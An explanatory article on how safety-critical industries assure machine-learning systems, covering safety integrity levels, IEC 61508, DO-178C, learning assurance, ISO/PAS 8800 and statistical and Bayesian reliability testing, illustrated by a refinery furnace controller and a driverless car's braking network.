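# How safety-critical industries assure AI systems: procedural controls and evidence of correct decisions

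## What has to be shown about an AI system's decisions

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably, and also the work of establishing that confidence. Chemical plants, refineries, nuclear sites, aircraft, trains, ships and road vehicles depend on it because a wrong decision by their control equipment can kill. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the aim as having good reasons to believe that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so very rarely, at a stated rate such as once in a million demands (occasions that call for a safety system to act). Engineers developed their methods for reaching such figures on conventional hardware and software. The same industries are now beginning to use artificial intelligence, particularly machine learning, in which software takes its behaviour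 from data instead of from rules a programmer wrote.

Two examples show the difficulty. In a refinery, a furnace heats crude oil flowing through metal tubes. A neural network (a machine-learning model made of many simple, connected calculations) adjusts the flow of fuel to the burners. Too much fuel for the available air leaves unburnt gas that can explode in the furnace, and too much heat can burst a tube. On a city street, a driverless vehicle uses cameras and other sensors to decide when to brake.

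### Correct decisions, safe decisions and luck

A correct decision is an output that meets a stated requirement for the situation the system is actually in. A safe decision puts or keeps the equipment in a safe state, meaning that the hazard is absent or under control, as when a furnace's fuel valve is closed. A good outcome means only that nobody was harmed. The three often occur together, but an assessor who treats them as the same will misread the evidence.

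If the furnace network misreads a healthy flame as a failing one and shuts off the fuel, the decision is wrong and the plant may lose a day's production, but the decision is safe. In functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective equipment of this kind, IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, classes the spurious operation of a safety function as a "safe" failure. If the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who steps off the kerb, and the pedestrian notices it and steps back, nobody is hurt and accident statistics do not change. The decision was still both wrong and unsafe, and the vehicle is likely to repeat it with a pedestrian who does not see the vehicle coming.

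A decision can also be correct and unsafe. If engineers set a fuel limit for one grade of fuel gas and the refinery later switches to a richer one, the network can stay within the limit and still overheat the tubes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that failures in complex systems often come from unexpected interactions among components that all meet their requirements, and that the requirements may be faulty. This is why engineers separate verification, which checks a system against its specification, from validation, which checks it against what the user needs. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, expresses the distinction as "did we build the thing right?" and "did we build the right thing?"

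What counts as safe also depends on the application. A failed train can stop, but some chemical processes need continued action, such as emergency cooling, to reach a safe state. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for Britain's nuclear regulator, notes that designers can tune many AI systems to favour recoverable mistakes, such as a face-recognition gate that favours refusing entry. A furnace network can similarly be tuned to favour shutdown, though this loses production. A vehicle has less scope for this because hard braking in fast traffic is also hazardous.

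The larger problem is that conventional assurance assumes a complete specification, and nobody can write down the correct decision for every input. There is no rule for identifying a pedestrian from the pixels of an image, and the best fuel setting for a furnace in a given minute may not be precisely known. Adelard observes that if engineers could state the expected behaviour for every possible input, they could probably build the system without AI. Instead, they write a broad requirement, such as "identify people in the image", and let the system learn the detail from data.

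### Learning from data

Training turns data into a model. In supervised learning, each training example is labelled with the expected answer, such as a box drawn around each person in an image. In reinforcement learning, the developers supply a measure of success, called a reward, and training adjusts the model to increase it without the developers specifying how. In both cases, the developers' choice of data, labels or reward serves as part of the specification. If the training images contain no wheelchair users, the effective specification omits them, even if the written requirement includes them.

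Developers usually hold back some data to check progress during training. They call this validation data, though it has little to do with validation in the engineering sense above. They use a separate set, the test data, to measure the finished model. The test data must be independent of the training data, because a model can do well on examples it has already seen without having learned anything general. It must also resemble the conditions of use, or the score will not measure performance on the intended task.

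Those conditions have to be limited to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. The vehicle's ODD might cover certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. The furnace's might cover a range of crude oils, fuel gases and loads, and exclude start-up. Conditions can drift even within the ODD. Furnace tubes foul over the years, so the temperatures the network receives in its fifth year may differ from those it was trained on. A difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use is called distribution shift.

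Most of what follows concerns fixed models, which stop learning before they enter service. A continuously learning model keeps updating itself from what it encounters in service. That helps where conditions change slowly, but it means an assessment may no longer describe the system in use. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the international standards bodies, warns that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation because the model's behaviour gradually departs from what the engineers tested. Assuring such a system would require showing that every change it could make to itself is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases.

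### Random and systematic failure

Equipment fails in two different ways. One is random failure, which the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs defines as a failure that occurs at a random time when a hardware mechanism degrades a component. For example, a temperature sensor in the furnace might burn out. Engineers can collect failure rates for such sensors, install two or three instead of one, and calculate the benefit.

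A systematic failure results from a mistake in the specification, the design or, for a machine-learning model, the training. It recurs whenever the triggering conditions recur, and only a change to the design or procedure removes it. Duplication does not help, because if the vehicle's network fails to recognise a person carrying a large sheet of plywood, a second copy of the network will too. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) therefore lists separate defences for each type of failure. It lists redundancy, fault detection and periodic testing against random failure, and a properly managed development lifecycle, independence and diversity of technology against systematic failure.

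Machine learning does not fit neatly into this division. A fixed network normally produces identical outputs from identical inputs, so its mistakes are systematic in principle. Adelard argues that in practice engineers cannot characterise the inputs that lead to failure, and that it is more practical to treat the failures as if they were random. This is reasonable, but while the failure rate of a worn-out sensor depends mainly on the sensor and its surroundings, a network's also depends on how often it receives the inputs it gets wrong. The same vehicle software could have a much higher failure rate outside a school than in a quiet suburb.

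### Adviser, controller or safety function

How much this matters depends on the job the AI does. HSE lists several jobs for a plant's control systems, including informing the operator, keeping the process within normal limits, and detecting the onset of a hazard and stopping it. AI can be used for any of these jobs.

When the furnace network acts as an adviser, it recommends a fuel setting and a person decides whether to apply it. The network can still affect safety under this arrangement. The International Electrotechnical Commission's basic guide to IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, counts a decision-support tool as safety-related where erroneous results affect safety (IEC, 2004). The person is also not a strong barrier against a wrong recommendation. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action about once in ten demands,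 and allows one in a hundred at best, where the design of alarms, instructions and training has received exceptional care. Recognising that a plausible recommendation is mistaken is probably harder than responding to a clear alarm.

As a controller, the network sets the fuel flow itself, within limits, and a separate protective system (a "trip") can close the valve. If the two are independent, the rate at which both fail together is the controller's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the trip fails when needed. HSE does not let a plant claim better than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running, for a control system that has not been engineered as safety-related. With a trip that fails once in a hundred demands, both should fail together about once in 1,100 years. If the network loses control of the furnace ten times as often, that figure drops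 to about 110 years, even though the trip is unchanged.

An AI system may also perform a safety function, which is an action that prevents or limits a specific hazard. For example, it may decide whether a valve must close. Its errors then lead directly to the hazard unless something else intervenes. ISO/IEC noted in 2024 that mature functional safety standards did not cover the use of AI, and that some explicitly forbade it.

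The refinery can choose among these arrangements because a simple pressure or temperature switch can detect danger without any AI. The self-driving car has fewer options because, as Bloomfield and Rushby observe, its guard has to know where the other road users are, which is difficult without machine learning. The guard may then share the weaknesses of the AI it protects against.

### How rare is rare enough

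Functional safety requires specifying what a protective function must do and how reliably it must do it. The IEC guide illustrates this with a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. When someone lifts the cover by 5 mm or more, the motor must lose power and the brake must stop the blade within one second. The guide assigns this function safety integrity level 2, which specifies how reliably it must work.

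A safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four bands of required reliability for a safety function. A risk assessment determines the level, which is higher when the possible injury is worse and people are exposed to the hazard more often. If the function is needed no more than about once a year, engineers measure its reliability as the probability that it fails when called on. If it acts more often or continuously, they use the number of dangerous failures per hour. *Safety integrity levels*, O'Sullivan's overview for practising engineers, gives the bands for both measures.

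| Level | Called on rarely: probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous use: failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The middle and right-hand columns are equivalent at roughly one demand a year. A trip that fails once in a hundred demands and receives one demand a year fails once in a hundred years, or a little over 10⁻⁶ times an hour. The furnace trip belongs in the middle column and the vehicle's braking decisions in the right-hand one. In both cases the level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve or brake, including any critical action by a person, so a network cannot meet a SIL by itself.

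Aviation's best-known safety target is a strict limit on catastrophic failures, meaning those that cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Under *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a manufacturer should show that each catastrophic failure condition has an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. The target applies to each condition separately, so an aircraft with a hundred of them, all just meeting it, would have a combined probability of catastrophic failure of about one in ten million per hour. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure can be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is.

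Engineers can calculate a probability of failure for hardware from the failure rates of its parts, but they have no comparable calculation for design mistakes. For software, IEC 61508 therefore requires methods and lifecycle measures that become more rigorous as the safety integrity level (SIL) rises. The FAA likewise treats its numbers as a supplement to engineering judgement, and relies on "development assurance", a disciplined process of checking, to find errors in requirements and design. A SIL claimed for conventional software is thus largely a claim about how people built it. Much of the disagreement among experts is about whether that kind of claim also works for a trained network.

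### Two kinds of procedure, five kinds of evidence

A "procedural control" is a required way of working, in either development or operation. Development procedures are reviews, checks on the training data, and traceability, the record that links each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. They can affect decisions only through the system they produce. Operating procedures are rules such as human approval of large changes in fuel flow, a log of every decision, and a ban on installing a retrained network without authorisation. These can stop a bad decision during operation, if the people involved notice it in time. An organisation can be strong in one kind and weak in the other. A company with excellent records of how it built its braking software may have no workable plan for the safety driver, and a plant with strict operating rules may know very little about how its supplier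 trained the model.

The five main approaches to justifying confidence in an AI system differ in what the assessor examines. For control of the development process, the assessor examines the developers' work for evidence that they followed the procedures a standard requires. Statistical validation uses the system's behaviour in tests or operation to estimate how often it fails, with a stated level of confidence. Formal verification is a proof that a mathematical model of the system satisfies a stated property for every input in a defined set. Runtime monitoring uses a separate automatic component to monitor the running system, which can override the AI or move the equipment to a safe state. A safety case is the whole argument for why all the evidence, from any of the other approaches, shows that the system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment.

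## The case for controlling how the system is built

Standards committees, certification bodies and functional-safety assessors have traditionally based their confidence in a system on how it was built. They reason that systematic failures in hazardous equipment must be kept too rare to count. The furnace trip, for instance, should fail no more than about once in a century. If a software mistake caused a failure, the engineers would correct the software, and the old records would describe a program no longer in use.

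Field experience is hard to collect even for ordinary devices. In a university course chapter on IEC 61508, M. A. Lundteigen cites a suggestion from the certification company Exida that a manufacturer needs 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications before relying on a device's record. A thousand devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate those hours, and an upgrade can invalidate the data.

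The alternative is for developers to try to prevent mistakes, search for any that remain before the system enters service, and keep records so that an outsider can check the search. According to Lundteigen, the aim is to keep the effect of systematic faults negligible compared with the failure rate that the safety integrity level (SIL) allows. Whether following the procedures achieves this is disputed, and a later section covers the evidence.

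### Techniques graded by hazard

IEC 61508 divides software development into steps, which engineers usually draw as a V. Going down the left side, they turn a safety requirement into an architecture, then a detailed design, then code. Going up the right side, they test the modules, the assembled modules and the complete system against the matching descriptions on the left.

Lundteigen gives the example of a requirement to shut down a chemical reactor when its pressure is high. The architecture assigns the shutdown logic to a particular safety controller. The detailed design names the pressure transmitter, the valve, and the card and channel that connect each of them to the controller. This traceability lets an assessor follow the requirement down to a single wire, or start from the wire and find out why it is there.

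The standard then lists techniques for each step and rates them by SIL. Developers must use mandatory techniques. They may omit a highly recommended one only if they explain why, and they may replace a recommended one with something comparable without explanation. "Not recommended" is a strong warning against a technique, and developers who use it anyway should justify it. Some entries specify how effective the technique must be. The table gives examples from Lundteigen's chapter.

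| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documenting each step of hardware development | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, low | Mandatory, medium | Mandatory, high |
| Mathematical specification of hardware | No recommendation | Recommended, low | Recommended, medium | Recommended, high |
| Programming language with strict data types | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |
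| Checks on error-prone language features | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended | Highly recommended |

Manufacturers build some of these rules into their tools. When an engineer programs one of ABB's safety controllers, the editor can block a program from loading if it breaks a rule for its SIL. Independent assessors then review the project by spot-checking the main documents and questioning the staff, typically over a visit of one or two days. In the process industry, one such assessment must take place before start-up and others at intervals during operation.

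Aircraft software follows DO-178C, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. It relies on objectives more than on named techniques. The worst effect a failure could have determines the software's level, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives, level D has 26 and level E has none. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must check many of the results.

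Two of its requirements are especially important for neural networks. One is traceability in both directions, so that every requirement leads to code and every piece of code leads back to a requirement. Code without a requirement may do something nobody asked for. The other is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code runs in tests that engineers write from the requirements. If the tests never reach a line, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

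Suppose software should allow reverse thrust only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, but a programmer types "or" instead of "and". At level C, the tests must execute every statement. A test with the wheels down and the lever pulled can do that, and the faulty program passes it. At level B, the condition as a whole must also come out both true and false. The engineers add a test in the air with the lever untouched, and the program passes again. At level A, the tests must also show that each part of the condition can change the result on its own, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. This requires a test in the air with the lever pulled, which the program fails by allowing reverse thrust.

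### Why a neural network defeats both methods

The braking network from the previous section consists of layers of small calculations. Each calculation takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a stored number called a weight, and adds the results. It often replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. The network takes in pixels and produces a score for whether a pedestrian is present. There may be millions of weights. Training adjusts them slightly, over and over, in whatever direction reduces the errors on the training images.

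An engineer can point to the line of the reverse-thrust program that implements a requirement. A requirement to detect a wheelchair user at 40 metres in rain can be traced only to the network as a whole, because the weights that help to detect the wheelchair also help to detect cyclists and ignore lamp posts. A reviewer therefore cannot check the requirement by reading the network, or find unwanted behaviour by looking for parts without a purpose. After retraining, engineers cannot retest only one part, since any weight may have changed.

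Making the network smaller helps only a little. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, notes that even reduced networks have too many parameters for anyone to understand what each contributes to meeting the requirements. It suggests dividing networks into modules, which makes tracing and verification easier.

Requirements are also difficult to trace when they are as broad as "detect all pedestrians". ISO/IEC pointed to a partial solution in standards for industrial sensors that detect people. These standards break detection into measurable functions, such as a certain number of pixels or samples returning a value within a tolerance. Such a requirement can be traced whatever the software technology, although the trace still cannot extend into the neural network.

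Structural coverage fails for a different reason. It shows which branches in the code the tests have taken, and conventional programs express many of their decisions as branches. Deep networks, as ISO/IEC observed, do not typically have branching statements, and what they have learned is in the weights. The program that runs the network is mostly loops that multiply and add, so a single image, even a blank one, can execute practically every line. A network with random weights, which recognises nothing, would achieve the same coverage as a well-trained one.

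Engineers can't cover every possible input instead of the code, because the number of possible grey images of just 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than 24,000 digits. Researchers have looked for other measures of coverage. In a 2021 NASA presentation, *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, Brat described the agency's work on coverage for neural networks as early.

The older methods still work for the ordinary software around the network. ISO/IEC gave the example of developers who train a model with TensorFlow, a general-purpose tool, and then use TensorRT, which is certified, to convert it for the product. An assessor can use such methods to establish that the vehicle performs the network's arithmetic correctly, but needs other evidence that the network detects pedestrians.

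### What IEC 61508 says about AI

The software part of IEC 61508, in its 2010 edition, lists AI as a fault-correction technique for software architecture. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip manufacturer Analog Devices, the standard makes no recommendation for or against AI at SIL 1 and rates it "not recommended" at SIL 2 to SIL 4. The post also quotes a more favourable remark from another part of the standard, that AI could support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels of a system.

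Lundteigen's chapter goes further and describes the 2010 edition as not permitting AI. That is usually the effect, but the rating itself allows a justified exception. Lundteigen also explains why a justification would be hard to write. Under the standard, a system should have a correct specification, no design faults, a design simple enough to understand, and predictable behaviour. A trained network's specification is partly implicit in its data, and nobody can review its behaviour by reading code.

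In 2022, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, a German commission on occupational safety and standards, found no usable information on AI in the IEC 61508 standard and no plan to add any in the revision then under way.

That plan has since changed. IEC (2026) lists a clarification of how the standard applies to AI among the changes in the third edition's general part. The final vote on that part is due to close on 13 November 2026. The software part reached the IEC as a final draft on 1 June 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

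The new edition will not contain a full method for assuring neural networks. BSI, Britain's national standards body, put the draft out for comment. It sorts AI software into classes and applies IEC 61508 directly to class I. For class II, developers must also meet requirements in a separate document, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

### Sorting AI by technology and by use

The classes come from TR 5469. AI belongs to class I if developers can build and review it using existing functional safety standards. A simple linear formula whose values an engineer chose by hand could qualify. AI belongs to class II if those standards are insufficient but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk enough. For class III, ISO/IEC knew of no suitable methods when it published the report in January 2024. A product can contain several classes, for example when a class II network runs on class I software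 libraries.

ISO/IEC combined these classes with usage levels, which describe how the AI could affect safety. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the furnace and the vehicle.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system and able to make automatic decisions | A network that decides when the vehicle brakes |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system but unable to make automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses a faulty sensor |
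| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates the furnace's trip logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions by the function | A tool that helps to develop a sensor display |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A furnace controller whose errors make the trip act more often |
| D | Separated so that it cannot affect the safety function | A maintenance planner on an isolated computer |

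At level D, developers can use any class of AI under the existing rules, including a model that keeps learning in service. At every other level, ISO/IEC allowed only models that finish learning during development, and it had no solution for class III.

One of the report's examples closely resembles the braking case. In it, a car has a mission layer that plans and drives, and a protection layer that can order a protective stop. A deep neural network processes the camera images. ISO/IEC assigned the network to level A1 and class II, and identified seven properties its developers would have to address. These include whether anyone can specify what a pedestrian looks like in an image, whether the network can handle cases between its training examples, and whether small changes to an image alter the output.

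The classification is useful for deciding where effort should go, but it depends heavily on judgement. The network belongs to class II because ISO/IEC considered the available methods adequate for these properties, and the example does not derive a failure rate from them. TR 5469 is also only a technical report, so it informs developers but sets no requirements.

The TS 22440 series is meant to supply the requirements, guidance and worked examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for the guidance describes a joint working group of AI specialists and the functional safety committee responsible for IEC 61508. The series is still in draft, and the comment period on the ISO/IEC committee draft of the examples closed on 11 April 2026. A developer of a class II braking network therefore faces a new edition of IEC 61508 that refers to unfinished requirements.

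### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposes a more detailed version of the missing methods. Its process, called learning assurance, adds a second V for data and training to the conventional V, forming a W. The steps can also be applied to the braking network.

The developers begin by describing the operational design domain in measurable terms, such as vehicle speed, rainfall and the distance to a pedestrian. EASA also includes conditions that affect the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and blur caused by vibration. From these, the developers derive requirements for the data: where the images must come from, how accurate the labels must be, and which situations the images must represent, such as wheelchair users at night. Vehicle and machine-learning experts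 then review these requirements for gaps.

The next step is data management, in which the developers collect and label the images, record every change to them, and divide them into separate training, validation and test sets. They also check the result against the data requirements. Labels need checking too, because a network trained on images with pedestrians labelled as background will learn the mistake. Brat described a NASA tool that can expose incorrect training data by comparing each example with its nearest neighbours.

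During training, the developers record the network's design, the training settings and their reasons for choosing one candidate over another. They compare candidates on the validation set, then fix the chosen network's weights and verify it on the test set. They verify each requirement separately, because a network can do very well overall and still miss most wheelchair users at night. They also check how it responds to small disturbances, such as noise in the image.

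The EASA draft that Brat reviewed called for measurable guarantees that performance would carry over to new data. Brat objected that the suggested methods assumed the new data would resemble the old, and so would produce too much confidence in tasks such as recognising a runway. NASA's researchers instead built a series of test sets that differed more and more from the training images, and looked for the point where performance dropped. For the braking network, the series might go from familiar streets to unfamiliar ones, and then to another city.

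In the last step, integration, engineers convert the trained network into a form that runs on the vehicle's computer, often by storing the weights less precisely or removing some of them. ISO/IEC warned that such changes can reduce performance and need careful analysis. The developers therefore retest the converted network, then test it together with the cameras and brakes. From here on, development follows the conventional V-model.

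Learning assurance restores a kind of traceability. Developers can trace the requirement for wheelchair users at night to a set of training images and then to a test result, without having to trace it to a weight. This is weaker than a link to a line of code, because including the images doesn't show that the network learned the case. The test has to show that, and it covers only a sample of wheelchairs, streets and nights.

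### Road vehicles and management systems

Carmakers have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two existing vehicle standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics, such as a failed processor. ISO 21448 covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as a camera system that cannot recognise a person behind a sheet of plywood.

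ISO/PAS 8800 applies both ideas to AI. Developers derive the AI's safety requirements from the vehicle's and manage the datasets through a separate lifecycle. They then verify the model, analyse its possible errors and continue to monitor it after release. They also have to use the results to argue that the AI is safe enough for its role. Much of this overlaps with learning assurance, but ISO/PAS 8800 starts from hazards on the road.

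ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines it uses to govern its AI work. A certificate means an auditor has found that, within a stated scope, the organisation assesses the risks and effects of its AI, assigns people to deal with them, audits itself and corrects problems.

The certificate does not cover the performance of any particular model. The auditor does not measure how often the braking network misses pedestrians or assign it a SIL, so two certified companies could build networks with very different failure rates. The certificate gives a safety assessor reason to expect that records exist and that someone is responsible for them, but the assessor still has to examine the records for the product being assessed.

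### What only the records can establish

A test result applies to one version of a network and one set of images. To rely on it, an assessor needs to know that the vehicle contains the same version and that the developers did not train the network on the test images. The assessor cannot establish either fact by observing the network's behaviour. Two versions may drive identically for months and differ only when a pedestrian carries something unusual, and a network may score highly whether or not it was trained on the test images.

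EASA recommends strict version control so that only tested and approved models enter service. Developers can calculate a digital fingerprint of the tested file, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and compare it with the fingerprint of the file in each vehicle. The version record must also cover the conversion software and the steps that prepare the camera image, because a change in either can alter the output even if the original weights stay the same.

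Test data is hard to keep separate from training data. Brat gave the example of video, where assigning frames to the training and test sets at random puts nearly identical frames in both. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a vehicle moves less than half a metre between frames, so a test frame will show almost the same street and pedestrian as a neighbouring training frame. Brat reported that this overlap leads to large overconfidence in the network's accuracy. NASA's researchers instead assigned whole blocks of video to one set or the other, and discarded the frames at the edges of the test blocks.

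The separation between training and test data can also break down gradually. If developers test a network, study its mistakes, retrain it and test it again on the same images, they are using the test set to guide training, even though no test image enters the training set. A log of every test and everyone with access lets an assessor see how often this has happened. EASA expects strict independence between the datasets for the most critical uses, and suggests some overlap could be acceptable for less critical ones.

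An outside laboratory that tested the network on its own secret images could remove the need to trust the developer's log. But the laboratory would need its own records to show that the images had stayed secret and that the network the developer installed was the one it had submitted.

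## The case for measured performance

An assessor can use records to confirm that a vehicle contains the network its developers tested. But statisticians, many reliability theorists and the operators of driverless cars hold that the only convincing way to find out whether that network brakes for pedestrians is to watch the system make decisions and count how often it gets them wrong.

The Royal Statistical Society, Britain's professional body for statisticians, made this argument twice in 2026. *AI is Statistics*, published in March, warns that without statistical evaluation the assessment of AI becomes "subjective, and audit based". *AI regulation needs statistics*, published in July, calls one-off approval a weak form of oversight, because AI systems often change after approval and can work well in one setting and badly in another. The Society wants regulators to insist on evaluation in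 the settings where people use the systems, and to have the power to make firms produce evidence they do not already hold.

The Society's examples are health data, education and financial advice. An AI tutor answers many questions a day, so counting its mistakes soon gives a usable estimate of its error rate. The furnace trip may face one real demand a year, and its engineers need to know how reliable it is before the first one.

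### How many successes are enough

Suppose the engineers test the trip on *n* demands and it works every time. If its true probability of failure on each demand is *p*, it has a probability of 1 − *p* of passing one test. If the demands are independent, it has a probability of (1 − *p*)ⁿ of passing them all. The engineers choose *n* so that a trip as bad as *p* would have no more than a 5% chance of getting through:

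(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the number of demands is about 3/*p*. The table gives the exact figures, rounded up, with the SIL that begins at each probability.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Failure-free demands needed | Level that begins here |
|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 1 time in 10 | 29 | SIL 1 |
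| Fails less than 1 time in 100 | 299 | SIL 2 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 | 2,995 | SIL 3 |
| Fails less than 1 time in 10,000 | 29,956 | SIL 4 |

The 95% is the chance that the test would reveal a trip that fails, on average, once in a hundred demands. Such a trip would fail at least once in 299 demands about 19 times out of 20. Thecheck does not give the probability that the particular trip being tested is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe beforehand.

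At one demand a year, 299 real demands would take 299 years, so the engineers have to create demands artificially. Bloomfield and Rushby describe strict conditions for these tests. The engineers must draw them at random from the operational profile, which is the set of demands that occur in service, in their actual proportions. The test equipment must reproduce the real environment, and the engineers need a reliable way to judge whether each response was right. This last condition is easy to meet for a pressure trip, which should close the valve above a certain pressure. For a pedestrian detector, however, somebody has to label the images, and mistakes in the labels distort the score.

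It is also easy to collect test results that aren't independent. A video of one person crossing a street may contain 300 frames, but if the network detects the person in the first frame, it will probably do so in the rest, so 300 successes provide little more evidence than one.

On the simple model above, a test plan that allows one failure needs about 4,740 demands, instead of 2,995, to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. That increase is smaller than Bloomfield and Rushby suggest when they call the number of tests needed "astronomical" if any fail. The practical difficulty is that the engineers will correct the fault and then have to start counting again.

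### Failures too rare to test for

For a system that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a test time of about three divided by the failure rate. To claim less than one failure in a billion hours, the figure the FAA associates with catastrophic failures, engineers would need three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli made this objection in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that suitable testing could take 114,000 years. The exact figure depends on the test plan and the confidence required, but it is impractically long for any plausible choice. Testing is feasible for more modest claims, down to about one failure in 10,000 demands, and engineers have used it to assess a nuclear reactor's protection system.

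Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar limit with a different argument. If a system has run for some number of hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, its chance of running that long again without failing is only about 50–50. Bloomfield and Rushby apply this to aircraft. A billion hours of testing without a failure would give even odds of no failure in the next billion, and the test would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once.

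Road deaths are more common than catastrophic aircraft failures, so less testing is needed to measure the safety of cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, started from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than twelve years to cover that distance.

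A modest improvement takes much longer to show, because the fleet will have some deaths and its death rate must be distinguished from one that is only slightly higher. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives Kalra and Paddock's requirement for showing a 20% improvement as 4.97 billion miles. A fleet 20% safer would still have about 43 deaths over that distance.

Matching human drivers may not be enough. Bloomfield and Rushby quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near good enough, because 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think a plausible target is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. Under the zero-failure rule, showing a hundredfold improvement would take 27.5 billion miles without a death.

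### Adding what the assessor already knows

These figures are based only on test results, but in practice the assessor also knows something about how the developers built the system. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) object in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that the earlier mileage calculations left this knowledge out, although it could be a substantial advantage if the design gives strong grounds for expecting safety.

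In Bayesian inference, the assessor assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates before the test, and the test results then raise or lower those probabilities. The initial probabilities are called the prior. An ordinary prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody has evidence for that much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the beliefs that the assessor can defend, and finds the worst answer that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

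Suppose a furnace trip uses simple conventional software. After reviewing the design, an assessor is 90% confident that the software contains no faults and will never fail, and claims nothing about the remaining 10%. The trip then passes 1,000 independent demands.

If a faulty trip failed once in ten demands, it would almost certainly have failed during the test, so the results practically rule that out. If it failed once in a billion demands, it would have passed, but it would also add almost nothing to the risk. The worst case lies in between. If a faulty trip fails with probability *x*, the expected probability of failure on the next demand is:

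0.1 · *x* · (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰ / [0.9 + 0.1 · (1 − *x*)¹⁰⁰⁰]

The numerator is the risk from a faulty trip that happened to pass the test. The denominator is the probability that the trip would pass, whether faulty or not. The expression has a maximum of 0.000039, or about one failure in 25,000 demands, when *x* is about 0.00104. An assessor who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would get about one in 1,000 from the same test.

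The result depends heavily on the 90% prior confidence. With 50% confidence, the same 1,000 demands give a worst case of 0.00028, and with 99% they give 0.0000037. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% lowers the worst case slightly more than running 10,000 demands instead of 1,000.

Assessors have to justify the 90% with the process evidence described in the previous section, such as design reviews, traceability and code analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the figure as a subjective probability. An assessor who is 95% confident that traditional assurance works accepts a 5% chance that the system still contains faults. A long record of similar software from the same developers would help to support such a number, but there is no formula for converting a completed review into a percentage. Conservative Bayesian inference protects the assessor from hidden optimism in the rest of the prior,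 but if the 90% is too high, the confidence in the result will also be too high.

Reusing a prior that was conservative in another assessment calls for the same caution. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) points out that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the justified beliefs, the statistical model and the claim. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) takes a similar approach to independence between tests. The assessor states how confident they are that the tests are independent or correlated, and the calculation gives the lowest confidence in the system that fits those beliefs.

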